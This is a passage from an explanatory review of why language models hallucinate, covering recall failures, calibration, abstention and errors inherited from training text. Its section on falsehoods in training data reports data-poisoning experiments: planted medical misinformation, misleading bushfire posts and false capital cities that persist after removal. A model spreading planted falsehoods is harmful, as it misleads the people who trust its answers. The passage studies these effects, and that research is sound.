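Gemini 3 Pro fails to recall 26% of the facts without thinking and 11% with it, while GPT-5 fails to recall 34% without thinking and 12% with it. GPT-5.2 fails to recall 17.6% even with thinking, and it has neither encoded nor worked out another 6.8%, so recall failures account for 72% of its errors.

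Calderon and colleagues conclude from the Gemma models that larger size helps a model store facts but does not necessarily help it recall them. Their figures show, however, that the larger model recalls a greater share of the facts it has encoded. Without thinking, the 1-billion-parameter model recalls 6% of its encoded facts, and the 27-billion-parameter model recalls 47%. The total number of recall failures still grows because the larger model has encoded many more facts.

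### Does the test overstate recall failures?

A model counts as having encoded a fact if it passes at least one of two storage tasks, but it counts as knowing the fact only if it passes all four recall questions. If a model had an independent 95% chance of passing each of the six, it would count as encoding 99.75% of the facts but knowing only 81%. The test would report recall failures for 18.5% of the facts, even though the recall questions were no harder than the storage tasks. The real effect is smaller, because a model that passes one question about a fact is likely to pass the others. Calderon and colleagues chose the unequal rules deliberately, arguing that reproducing a fact in any context is enough to show storage, whereas knowing it should mean answering correctly even when the question is reworded or reversed.

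The wording of a question made no significant difference to the results, but its direction did. GPT-5 without thinking passed both questions in Wikipedia's direction (asking for the bassist, in the example) for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded, and all four questions for about 65%. For users who ask only in Wikipedia's direction, the recall failure rate would therefore be 17% of encoded facts instead of 35%.

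These rates count facts, so they aren't hallucination rates. By this definition, a model that always answers three of the questions correctly and always fails the fourth doesn't know the fact, although 75% of its answers are right. A model can also count as knowing a fact and still give a wrong answer in three out of eight attempts.

The passage may also help a model guess. Calderon and colleagues excluded answers that the preceding text gives away, such as South Africa for an airline based in Johannesburg, but about 100 words of context can still narrow the possibilities. If a model has stored 90% of the facts and can guess half of the rest from the passage, its measured storage will be 95%. The extra five points will count as recall failures unless the model can also guess those answers without the passage. The smallest Gemma model passed the storage test for 14.3% of the facts but recalled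 fewer than 1% without the passage, so many of its passes could be guesses. A larger model is probably better at guessing. Giving models similar passages about events after their training cutoff would measure how much guessing contributes.

Guessing can't easily explain the facts that models recover by thinking. Thinking let GPT-5 answer questions about 64% of the facts it had encoded but did not know directly, compared with 17% of the facts it had not encoded. Since the questions also require no chain of reasoning, most of the recovered facts were probably already in the model. The evidence is weaker for the 11–12% of facts that the two leading models fail to recall even with thinking, because the passage test is the only evidence that the models stored them.

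### Rare facts and the lower bound

Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least visited fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the most visited fifth. The results for Gemini 3 Pro, without thinking, were:

| Pages | Encoded | Known, as a share of encoded facts | Known, as a share of all facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most visited | 99.5% | 84.6% | 84.2% |
| Least visited | 94.5% | 63.3% | 59.8% |

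If the model had encoded rare facts as often as popular ones, but was no better at recalling those it had encoded, it would recall 63.0% of the rare facts. That would close only about 3 of the 24 points between the two groups. So for a leading model and facts of this kind, accuracy falls on rarer facts mostly because recall falls. Failed recall is therefore a third explanation for the accuracy curves in earlier sections, alongside missing facts and limited memory. Thinking helped more with rare facts (20.1 points) than with popular ones (11.3 points), but did not close the gap.

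Even the least visited pages are in Wikipedia, so the missing mass for this test, and therefore the floor, is probably close to zero, as it is for FACTS Parametric. A few facts, such as which museum received the fossil "Apex" on loan in December 2024, may be too recent for some models, but nearly all the errors are part of the excess that the bounds don't limit. A model that names the wrong bassist is making a claim that isn't in its training text, even though the text includes the correct answer.

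WikiProfile therefore shows that models can make many errors where the floor is near zero, but not how high the floor is for obscure facts. Suppose 10% of users' questions concern facts missing from a model's training text, such as a stranger's birthday, and the model gets 15% of the rest wrong, the same rate as on questions about Wikipedia facts. If it answers every question and almost never guesses a missing fact correctly, about 23.5% of its answers are wrong, and missing facts cause about 43% of those errors. On a test built from Wikipedia, almost none of the model's errors would come from missing facts. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend beyond the relatively prominent facts in an encyclopedia.

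### Questions that reverse a fact

Researchers knew before WikiProfile that models have trouble recalling facts in reverse. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named the problem in *The Reversal Curse*. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) describes their experiment, in which they fine-tuned models on sentences about fictitious people, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The training text only gave the name before the description. When prompted with the description, the models were no more likely to produce the right name than a random one.

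Whether such an error counts as a missing fact depends on the version of the theorem. Kalai and Vempala's bound applies to statements, and both word orders state the same fact, so nothing is missing. The 2025 bound applies to prompts, and the reversed question is a prompt whose answer never appeared in training. But that bound assumes the answers to different prompts are independent, and here one answer determines the other.

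In WikiProfile, GPT-5 passed the reversed questions for 74% of the facts it had encoded, compared with 82.9% for the direct ones. Twelve of the 13 models did worse in reverse. On multiple-choice questions, however, nine models did better in reverse and the other four did about equally well. With thinking, GPT-5's gap shrank from 9 points to 2. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models store the link in both directions but have trouble recalling it in one.

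Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, give a reason to doubt this. They compared training methods that reduce the reversal curse and found that the methods worked only when they trained the model to predict the entity it would later have to name. Their measurements of the models' internal representations were consistent with separate entries for the two directions, rather than one entry that works both ways. If so, a model that fails a reversed question may never have stored the reverse entry. It could still pass the multiple-choice version by taking each band on the list and checking its bassist in the forward direction. Thinking could work the same way, by proposing bands and checking them. Either way, the model has stored the fact, so the training text isn't the cause of the error. But calling the error a recall failure assumes that the model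 stored the fact in a form it can use in reverse, which the test can't show.

### How thinking helps recall

Thinking can help a model recall a fact, such as a bassist's name, even when there is nothing to work out. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found that part of the benefit comes from the extra computation. They replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. Compared with no thinking, this raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions, a set of simple template-based questions. A single copy of the sentence helped less, so the gain didn't come only from being in thinking mode. Very long repetitions helped less than moderate ones, and none matched real thinking.

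The content of the thinking also mattered. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the related facts the model wrote while thinking, removed any that gave away an answer, and put the rest in the prompt with thinking turned off. This recovered most of the improvement thinking had made to the chance that at least one of many attempts would be right. Recalling related facts apparently makes the target fact easier to recall, as a passage from Wikipedia does. But the model can also get the related facts wrong, and thinking that contained false facts was substantially more likely to end in a wrong answer.

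### Supplying the first token of the answer

A much smaller hint can also correct many errors. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) started each model's response with the first token of the correct answer and let the model finish it. They tested 16 openly available models, with 270 million to 72 billion parameters, on three sets of English questions. Their main results exclude one-token answers, because the hint would be the whole answer. The hint corrected 21.6% to 48.6% of errors. It also made some right answers wrong, which the last column takes into account.

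| Model | Error rate without the hint | Errors corrected | Error rate with the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 94% | 21.6% | 76% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 48% | 48.6% | 29% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 32% | 44.5% | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25% | 46.7% | 16% |

A random first token lowered accuracy by 23 points on average, so starting the response for the model doesn't help in itself. But the correct first token is also a clue. As Sok and colleagues point out, someone who learns that the host of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" can guess Paris without knowing the fact. They therefore compared the correct first token with a wrong one that suited the same type of answer and to which the model gave about the same probability. They used only questions for which the correct token was not among the model's own likely candidates. Four models continued the correct token more confidently than the wrong one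 in 60% to 67% of cases, where chance would give 50%. If a model recognised the correct token in some cases and chose at random in the rest, it would have recognised it in about 20% to 33% of all cases. This is good evidence that models have stored some of the answers they fail to begin, but many of the corrections could still be informed guesses.

Sok and colleagues also had Llama 3.1 70B reason without a hint about the questions whose answers the hint had corrected. They report that it reached 62% of those answers in at least one of 16 attempts. They treat this as a sign of stored knowledge and attribute the criterion to Calderon and colleagues. But WikiProfile excludes thinking from its storage test because a model can reach an answer by inference or an educated guess. Luck also plays a part when a model has 16 attempts.

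The same ambiguity appears with single words. Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Without Naming*, gave six models definitions and asked for the matching words. After a model had failed 21 times, giving it the first letter raised its success rate in English by 50 percentage points more than another round of attempts without the letter. In Chinese, giving it the first character raised the rate by 30 points. Xia and colleagues say their controls can't separate recalling a word from searching for one that fits both the definition and the letter.

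### Training a model to recall

Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, improved recall without giving hints. They used reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely, to train models to answer factual questions without thinking. A correct answer earned a reward and any other response earned nothing. They removed test questions about facts that also appeared in the training questions, so the models could not learn the test answers during training. The table shows accuracy before and after training.

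| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 30.2% → 46.4% | 22.8% → 36.9% | 21.4% → 34.1% |
| TriviaQA | 63.5% → 69.9% | 54.9% → 65.9% | 49.4% → 59.9% |
| PopQA | 23.5% → 31.4% | 21.1% → 27.5% | 17.0% → 22.3% |
| SimpleQA | 5.4% → 4.7% | 3.6% → 4.3% | 4.2% → 3.9% |

The average relative gain over all 12 results is 27%. Accuracy on Natural Questions also rose by about 15 points for a 72-billion-parameter model. These gains came without changing the pretraining text or adding information about the tested facts, so missing facts can't explain all of the original errors.

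Some of the improvement may come from learning what kind of answer a test requires. On PopQA, ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers brought Qwen to 22.1%, almost the same as reinforcement learning. But it brought Llama no gain on Natural Questions, so reinforcement learning must have done more there than teach the model what kind of answer to give.

To find out which errors the training fixed, Yang and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each question from the original model. Of the Natural Questions items that model had got wrong, training fixed about 52% of those with 9 to 16 correct samples, but only 6% to 13% of those with none. The trained models' advantage also nearly vanished when both versions had 256 attempts at each question. Yang and colleagues conclude that training takes answers the model could already produce, but rarely did, and makes them its most likely answers.

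The results with 256 attempts are weak evidence of storage on their own, because a model that guessed birthdays at random would get the right one at least once in that many attempts about half of the time. The repaired questions are better evidence, because the correct answer became the model's preferred one, and random guessing would not favor it. By contrast, performance on SimpleQA's difficult questions hardly improved. We would expect this if models of this size had never stored most of the answers, but correct answers may also have been too rare for the training to reward.

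Further training can also impair recall. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model for a specialist domain lowered its TriviaQA score from 65.0% to 44.0%, while its scores on two multiple-choice tests stayed stable or rose slightly. However, the multiple-choice tests cover different facts from TriviaQA. The TriviaQA score also requires an exact match with the reference answer, so some of the fall could reflect a change in how the model phrases its answers.

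### Wrong answer or "I don't know"

A recall failure becomes a hallucination only if the model states a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. WikiProfile prompts models to respond only with the answer and excludes replies such as "I don't know" from its grading. Such replies were rare, so nearly all of its recall failures are wrong answers. The same model might make fewer errors in a chatbot that let it decline, think for longer or search the web.

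To abstain at the right time, a model needs some sign that recall has failed. Sok and colleagues found that a model tends to spread its probability more widely over possible first tokens when its answer is wrong. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the spread is wider for the wrong one about 60% to 85% of the time, depending on the model and the test. Xia and colleagues found that internal measurements could distinguish failed from successful attempts to name a word. Two of these measurements worked before the model had produced any output. The models' stated confidence distinguished failures from successes no better than chance.

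One of their examples shows that a model can answer wrongly even when it has the option to abstain. Asked for a word for the belief that countries should manage their international relations independently, Qwen 2.5 72B answered "isolationism" 21 times out of 21. With the hint that the word began with "u", it answered "unilateralism" in all 20 attempts. But when it could reply that it didn't know the word, or that it knew the word but couldn't retrieve it, it again answered "isolationism".

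The warning sign is weaker when a model puts most of its probability on one wrong answer. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) studied wrong answers from nine post-trained models in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*. In 16% to 47% of these answers, the model had given at least 20% probability to first tokens that could begin the correct answer, and the share rose with model size. This overstates how often the models had the answer ready, because in about 80% of these cases the model chose a suitable first token and then went wrong, for example by continuing "Adam" with "Levine" instead of "Smith". Probability on a common first name is little evidence that the model had the right person in its distribution.

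In the remaining cases, the model chose a wrong first token despite giving substantial probability to the right ones. When the answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral, one model split about 50% of the probability among "Saint", "St" and other correct beginnings, but gave 31% to a single wrong token, "Mos". Sampling from these probabilities would have produced a correct beginning about half the time, but always choosing the most likely token produced a wrong one. In the post-trained Qwen models, the average probability of the chosen wrong token rose from 31% in the smallest to 57% in the largest, whereas in base models it stayed near 30% at every size. Large post-trained models may therefore show less uncertainty when recall fails, which makes it harder to turn these errors into abstentions.

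## Which errors come from false sources, faulty reasoning or misread documents?

A model can recall its training text perfectly and still be wrong if the text is wrong. The bounds exclude this case by assuming error-free text. The singleton rate also gives no information about mistakes on questions that a rule can settle, such as how many times a letter occurs in a word, or about mistakes in reading a document in the prompt. A model can answer both kinds of question without having seen the answer in training.

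### Falsehoods in the training text

Errors from false training text add to those from missing facts. Suppose the missing mass is 20%, and 5% of the answers in the training text are false. The memorising model from earlier sections repeats its training text 80% of the time, so false text adds 4 percentage points (5% of 80%) to the roughly 20 points from guessing.

False statements can also distort the singleton rate. Cleo's birthday appears once in the ten village documents. If an eleventh document gives a wrong birthday for her, the number of singletons rises by one under the 2024 definition, which counts statements, but falls by one under the 2025 definition, because the question about her birthday now has two answers in the text. A myth repeated on thousands of pages isn't a singleton under either definition.

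Early work on this problem concerned popular misconceptions. *Social Reasoning in Machines* (2026) explains that TruthfulQA, a 2022 benchmark, tests whether models repeat myths from their training data, such as the claim that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (2025) found that people were more likely than models to believe claims such as that everyone is either left-brained or right-brained. The web contains both these myths and their refutations, so what a model believes depends on how training weighs the two. According to Kalai and colleagues, post-training also reduces common misconceptions.

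### How training weighs true and false statements

A base model that matches its source gives each answer as often as it appears in the source. If 30% of the pages that answer a question repeat a myth, the model states the myth 30% of the time. A model that always gave the most common answer would avoid this myth, but it would state a myth every time if 70% of the pages supported it.

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, continued pretraining Qwen2.5 models on statements about 52 well-established facts and varied the share of statements that were false, such as that Marseille is the capital of France. The models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time when 10% of the statements were false, 27–33% when 50% were, and over 55% when 90% or more were. Typically, another 25–35% of answers were ambiguous. Excluding those, about 7–14% of answers were false with 10% false statements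 and 36–51% with 50%, which is close to the share of false statements in the text.

The models had already learned the correct answers in pretraining, and their answers changed more on familiar facts than on specialised ones. Frequent repetition of a fact in the original text therefore doesn't prevent later false text from changing a model's answer. But the added text contained only these statements, so each falsehood was far more prominent than it would be in a web-sized training set.

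Models are also more likely to adopt a falsehood when more training documents repeat it. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on documents supporting 40 false facts. The model's belief rate was 8% with one document per fact, 28% with 100 and 32% with 500. An error on a single web page is probably much less harmful than a widely copied one.

Even so, false text can do harm when it makes up a tiny share of the whole training set. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025) studied planted medical misinformation. Corrupting as little as 0.001% of the training data significantly increased the risk of medical harm, according to a summary by NYU Langone, a New York medical centre. This is compatible with the doses above, because the effect depends on the false share of the text on a given topic. In a training set of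 a trillion tokens, 0.001% is 10 million tokens. If the set contained only 90 million accurate tokens about a treatment, 10% of the text about it would be false.

Training might still favour the truth if errors are harder to predict than correct answers. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small transformers from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each shown once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. Krestnikov compared the probability of the correct solution with the total probability of all the wrong solutions the error generator could have produced. A model that only copied the training frequencies would give the correct solution a probability of 50%.

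When the errors were random, the model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59%. When all errors of a given type followed the same false rule, it gave the correct solution 49%, which shows no preference for it. The smaller models showed no preference for the correct solution in either condition. With one other false rule, the correct solution got 56%, an exception for which Krestnikov has no explanation. The results suggest that training can partly filter out scattered mistakes but often not a consistent misconception. However, the models were small and the problems artificial, and a model trained on web text may also learn which kinds of source are reliable.

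### Planted posts about bushfires

During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had actually taken legal action against 183 people and charged 24 with deliberately lighting fires. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained a Qwen3.5 model on the posts, on corrected versions of them, or on neutral text, keeping the amount and position of the text the same. They then asked each version of the model for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires, using prompts that did not contain the false claim.

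| Training text | Answers that asserted arson arrests |
|---|---|
| Misleading posts | 15 of 36 |
| Corrected posts | 3 of 36 |
| Neutral text | 1 of 36 |

The corrected posts discuss the same events as the misleading ones, so comparing them is a good test of what caused the models to make the claim. The size of the effect is uncertain because results varied between the three models trained on the misleading posts, which made the claim in 5, 2 and 8 of their 12 answers each.

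Only seven of the 15 false answers in the first experiment included the number 183, so a benchmark that checked only the number would miss the other eight. Tian and Rizoiu therefore varied the number and the wording separately. Passages that mentioned "arrests for arson" led to false claims about arrests in 58% of responses, even when they gave the correct number, 24. Passages that described charges led to no such claims, even when they gave 183.

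The measured rate also depends on how the question is asked. In another experiment, eight models trained on 1,000 false statements about each of several capitals, such as that Berlin is the capital of France. When Tian and Rizoiu compared the probabilities of the true and false capitals, the models gave the false one the higher probability 96–100% of the time. They also had a program choose a city based on each model's answers to seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital was one of four named cities. The program chose the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than it did for models trained on true statements.

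Qwen models kept giving false capitals after the false text was removed from their training. Over 2,048 further updates on text that left out the affected countries, the number of prompts on which their answers began with the false capital rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. Training on the true statements did suppress the false answers.

These rates depend on how much false text the experimenters used, so they don't measure what share of a chatbot's errors comes from false text. A developer could estimate that share by searching the training data for the claims made in a sample of wrong answers. A match would make false text a plausible cause, and retraining a smaller model without the matching pages would test whether those pages caused the errors.

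### Letter counting and other questions with a rule

In spring 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked several models how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials, and Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better, giving answers as high as 7. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, went through the word letter by letter and correctly found one D.

Kalai and colleagues attribute the wrong letter counts for DEEPSEEK to a poor model, meaning either that no model of a given type can represent the task well or that a particular model fits it badly. Missing facts can't explain the errors, because the question contains the word and counting follows a rule. Language models receive text as tokens, and DEEPSEEK becomes four: D, EEP, SEE and K. To answer at once, a model needs to have learned how each token is spelled and must combine the counts internally.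 Writing out the letters one by one breaks this into easy steps.

The comparison between R1 and V3 is suggestive but not controlled, because DeepSeek made R1 by further training V3's base model. The two therefore differ in training as well as in whether they reason before answering. Kalai and colleagues concede that unfamiliar questions could be part of the problem, although they consider the poor model more important. A better-controlled test would compare the same model with reasoning on and off. Putting spaces between the letters, so that each becomes its own token, would test the role of tokens separately.

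V3 failed this question in all ten trials, which suggests that its success rate on the question was below about 26%. That result doesn't establish an error rate for counting in general, let alone for later models. Counting errors should be easier to remove than errors about missing facts, since a model can work out the answer or run a short program. A web search may not help with counting.

Krestnikov gives a more controlled example of a poor model. In one comparison, transformers of four sizes trained on the same arithmetic problems with only correct solutions. The table shows the probability they gave to the correct solution, as a share of the total probability they gave to that solution and a set of wrong ones.

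| Parameters | Share given to the correct solution |
|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 64.1% |
| 12 million | 93.2% |
| 26 million | 97.3% |
| 86 million | 99.7% |

The training text contained no errors and was the same for every model size, so the differences come from the models. The smallest model assigned about a third of the probability to solutions that were not in that text.

Whether these mistakes count as hallucinations depends partly on the definition. Kalai and Vempala note that researchers often classify them as reasoning or arithmetic errors instead. Counting them raises a test's measured hallucination rate but doesn't change the lower bound that comes from missing facts.

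### Contradicting a supplied document

Models also make mistakes when they summarise, translate or answer questions about a text in the prompt. Kalai and Vempala call these closed-domain hallucinations and find "no clear statistical argument" that they must occur. Anyone with the document can check an answer against it, so a developer could filter out wrong answers. They add that OpenAI reported reducing these errors more than open-domain ones in GPT-4, which fits this view.

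How well filtering works depends on the checker. Suppose 5% of summaries contradict their document, and a checker catches 80% of those but also rejects 10% of the accurate ones. About 1.2% of the summaries that pass still contain a contradiction, and the checker rejects 13.5% of all summaries.

A related error, in which a summary adds something the document doesn't contain, may also have a statistical cause. People often add background knowledge when they summarise. If 10% of the summaries in the training text include such a detail, a calibrated base model will add one equally often. If 40% of the details it adds concern facts missing from its training text, about 4% of its summaries will contain an invention. A filter could remove the inventions, but the output would then no longer match the training text, so filtering trades calibration for accuracy, as it does with missing facts.

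Contradictions need another explanation. What the model learned in training may compete with the document, as in the earlier experiment with pairs of fictional people. The model may also misread the document, for example by attaching a date to the wrong event. Kalai and colleagues classify miscounting letters as an error that contradicts the prompt, and this error clearly doesn't depend on a competing memory.

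Researchers can separate these causes by changing the document. Suppose the training text gives 1932 as the year a bridge opened, and the prompt contains an article altered to say 1931. A model that answers 1932 is probably relying on memory. If it answers 1938, which the article gives as the year the bridge closed for repairs, it has misread the article. Repeating the test with an invented bridge would show how often the model misreads when it has no memory to rely on.

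Measuring the rate of such errors requires comparing each claim with the supplied text alone. OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT with browsing, described earlier, count incorrect claims, which could come from a misread page, the model's memory or a false page. Scientists created an example of the last kind when they invented a disease called bixonimania to see whether chatbots would recognise it as fake. In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether AI Knew It Was Fake*. If Copilot found this claim through a web search, its answer would pass a test of faithfulness to documents but fail a test of factual accuracy.

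### Does the general theorem explain how often errors occur?

Kalai and colleagues' general inequality relates a model's error rate to its error rate on the validity test. It applies to any prompt, including a counting question or a request to summarise a document, so it covers much more than missing facts. They describe it as an "organizing lens" for many kinds of error. The inequality assumes an error-free source, so it does not cover imitated falsehoods, which Kalai and colleagues do not treat formally.

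The inequality explains a rate only if we can work out the error on the validity test without looking at the model's answers. We can do this for missing facts because any classifier is wrong about half the time on them, as explained earlier. We can also do it for decoding a well-encrypted message. If no practical program can tell the right decryption from a wrong one, we know before training that a calibrated model will fail at the task.

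For letter counting, we have no such independent figure. Suppose a model answers the DEEPSEEK question with 2 half of the time and 3 the other half. The word has eight letters, so there are nine possible answers (0 to 8), of which eight are wrong. On the validity test, the model rejects the correct answer and accepts two of the eight wrong ones, so its error rate is 1/2 + 1/8, or 62.5%. The inequality then gives:

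| Term | Value |
|---|---|
| Twice the error rate on the validity test | 1.250 |
| Ratio of valid to wrong answers | −0.125 |
| Miscalibration | −1.000 |
| Floor | 0.125 |

The floor is 12.5%, although the model is wrong every time. Miscalibration is 1 because the model puts all its probability on answers that the source never gives. Calculating the floor also required the model's probabilities, which already show an error rate of 100%, so here the inequality restates part of what we already knew in terms of classification error.

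A bound based on the lowest error that any model of the same type could achieve, like the multiple-choice bound, would give a real explanation if someone could calculate that minimum for modern networks. But R1's success suggests that networks like V3 can count letters, at least when they write out the steps. If so, the minimum would be zero, as it is for networks large enough to store every birthday, and V3's failure would have to come from how developers trained or used it.

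The framework can easily accommodate different results, as invented references show. Models often invent references, although the singleton rate for references is probably low. Kalai and colleagues point out that this doesn't contradict a lower bound, and suggest poor representations as the cause, since a neural network is less reliable than a database of titles. That is plausible, but if the singleton rate had been high, missing facts would have explained the same errors. In their summary for OpenAI, they write that the analysis explains "which kinds of hallucinations should arise", which is a more modest claim than explaining how many.

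Researchers could test the framework more strictly by measuring classification difficulty separately from hallucination. They could train classifiers with the same architecture as a base model to tell valid statements from false ones about birthdays, letter counts, references and supplied documents, and then measure how often the base model makes errors of each kind. If the base model did not make the most errors on the kinds that are hardest to classify, even after allowing for miscalibration, classification difficulty would be a poor explanation of how often models hallucinate.

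## How much do post-training and the choice to answer change the rate?

The lower bounds hold for every model, but they guarantee a high error rate only if the model is close to calibrated. Most measured hallucination rates come from post-trained assistants, which may be far from calibrated and can also decline to answer.

### Are base models calibrated?

In their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues support the calibration premise with two charts from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. Before reinforcement learning, the probabilities that GPT-4 gave to answers A, B, C and D on multiple-choice questions closely matched how often those answers were right. They matched much less well afterwards.

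These charts provide little evidence about calibration over statements. The test supplies four candidates, each answered with a single letter, so the model doesn't have to come up with an answer or split its probability among different wordings. A model could be well calibrated on four listed dates and still be poorly calibrated over the 365 dates it might write without a list.

An auditor could measure the miscalibration in the 2025 bound more directly by sampling responses from the training source and from the model, then comparing the share in each sample whose probability exceeds the 1/W threshold described earlier. Nobody appears to have published this figure for a large model. Real text would also complicate the count, because an answer that can be worded several ways has its probability split among those wordings.

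Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, dealt with the problem of wording by having models answer each question 50 times and merging answers with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". They defined a model's confidence as the share of the 50 samples that gave the most common answer. A model is semantically calibrated if its most common answer is right 70% of the time on questions where its confidence is 70%, and likewise for other percentages.

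The study included over 650 tests on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of maths problems and two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a few words or a sentence, and the small ones were about as well calibrated as the large ones. Good calibration doesn't mean the models were accurate, as the earlier examples showed.

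Many of the post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. A comparison of three versions of Mistral 7B suggests that the type of post-training matters. The base model and a version fine-tuned to imitate example responses, with the same kind of loss as pretraining, were both better calibrated than a version also trained with direct preference optimisation. This method uses a different kind of loss to teach a model to favour preferred responses over rejected ones.

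Nakkiran and colleagues explain calibration in base models much as Kalai and colleagues do. If a model is right on only 60% of the questions on which it has 70% confidence, it could reduce its loss by lowering the probability of its most common answers to those questions. But it can learn this correction only if it can estimate, before writing the first word, how likely it is to end up with each answer. This is much harder for a maths problem that takes several steps than for a question about a country's capital. Base models that reasoned step by step on school maths problems were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but they gave it in far fewer than 100% of samples. Reasoning can therefore break calibration even without post-training, and the leading models of 2026 use both reasoning and post-training.

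Tests of semantic calibration come closer than the GPT-4 charts to measuring the miscalibration in the bound, but they don't measure the same quantity. If only the most common answer to each question had a probability above 1/W, the bound's miscalibration would equal the gap between average confidence and average accuracy. For birthdays, 1/W is 0.27%, so many less common answers would also exceed it, and the tests did not check those. The test questions also came from benchmarks instead of the training text. Still, the results make it plausible that miscalibration is small in base models that answer directly, which would leave their floor close to the singleton rate.

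### Two ways to lose calibration

The lower bound falls to zero once miscalibration reaches the singleton rate, or slightly earlier because of the other correction terms. The hallucination rate then depends on how the model lost its calibration. Suppose that a training text with 100 million examples always answers birthday questions, and that the singleton rate and the missing mass are both 20%. The four models in the table know every birthday in the text and differ only in how they respond to questions about other birthdays.

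| Response when the birthday is missing | Miscalibration | Floor | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses evenly among all dates | 0% | 18.0% | 19.9% |
| Abstains half of the time, otherwise guesses evenly | 10% | 8.0% | 10.0% |
| Always abstains | 20% | none | 0% |
| Always gives the same date for a given person | 19.9% | none | 19.9% |

The last model is overconfident, as many post-trained models are. The theorem gives it no floor, yet it makes as many errors as the calibrated model in the first row. Evidence that post-training breaks calibration therefore shows only that the theorem no longer rules out a low rate, not that post-training reduces hallucination. Kalai and colleagues accept this consequence. In a talk on their work, Vempala said that post-training could in principle bring hallucination down to zero.

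### Similar accuracy, very different error rates

Two small OpenAI models, o4-mini and the newer GPT-5-mini, show how much abstention matters in practice. For the *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues tested both on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, first with the question alone and then with an added instruction to make a best guess because only correct answers earn credit.

| Model | Instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
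|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | Question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | Question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | Told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | Told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

When given only the question, GPT-5-mini was 4.6 percentage points less accurate than o4-mini, but its error rate was 56 points lower. Earlier figures from OpenAI, which Kalai and colleagues quote in their summary for the company, show the same pattern. gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% of questions correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on 52%, while o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly, and abstained on 1%.

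OpenAI hasn't published either model's training data, so outsiders can't check which answers it contains. But a difference in missing facts probably didn't cause the gap. When both models guessed, their accuracy differed by less than two points, so they seem to have learned about equally many of the answers. Stronger evidence comes from GPT-5-mini alone. Adding one instruction raised its error rate from 20.8% to 76.7%, although its training text, and therefore its missing mass, stayed the same.

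Missing facts could still be one reason GPT-5-mini was unsure of so many answers. The comparison shows that the same uncertainty can produce very different hallucination rates, depending on whether the model answers anyway.

GPT-5-mini also chose fairly well when to abstain, though 57% of the answers it gave without being told to guess were wrong. Telling it to guess produced additional answers, and only about 9% of these were right, compared with 43% of the original answers. The 9% figure assumes that the instruction did not change the original answers.

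The hallucination rate also depends heavily on the denominator. Given the question alone, GPT-5-mini hallucinates on 20.8% of all questions, 57% of the questions it answers, and 25% of the questions it doesn't get right. AA-Omniscience uses the last of these measures. For o4-mini, the three rates are 77%, 79% and 97%.

### How can a model tell that it doesn't know?

Models carry other signs of how reliable their answers are, besides the signs of failed recall described earlier. Research that Kalai and colleagues cite, including a 2022 paper by Kadavath and others, found these signs in models' internal activations and in their replies to questions about their own certainty.

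Experiments by Nakkiran and colleagues add evidence that a model can predict its own answers. The researchers attached small adapters to Qwen2.5 base models and trained them to predict, from the question alone, the range of answers the model would produce and how often it would produce each. This didn't require the right answer. On school maths problems, the models whose adapters predicted their answers best were also the best calibrated. If a model can predict that its answers will vary widely, that is a good reason for it to abstain. But the adapters were given extra training to make this prediction, so the experiments don't show that an unmodified model uses the same information when it decides whether to answer.

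A model can also answer despite signs that it is unsure. GPT-5-mini did so when told to guess, and some models do so without being told. Anthropic reported "a surprising number of cases" in which Claude Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of.

The confidence that models state in words can also be poorly calibrated. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions, most models had calibration errors above 70% in mid-2025, according to the *Nature* paper. Calibration error compares stated confidence with accuracy, so it isn't a hallucination rate. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model would have no calibration error if it answered every question wrong and reported 0% confidence each time, yet it would hallucinate on every question.

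These findings show that models contain information about their uncertainty but don't always act on it. The findings don't identify the internal steps that turn uncertainty into a refusal.
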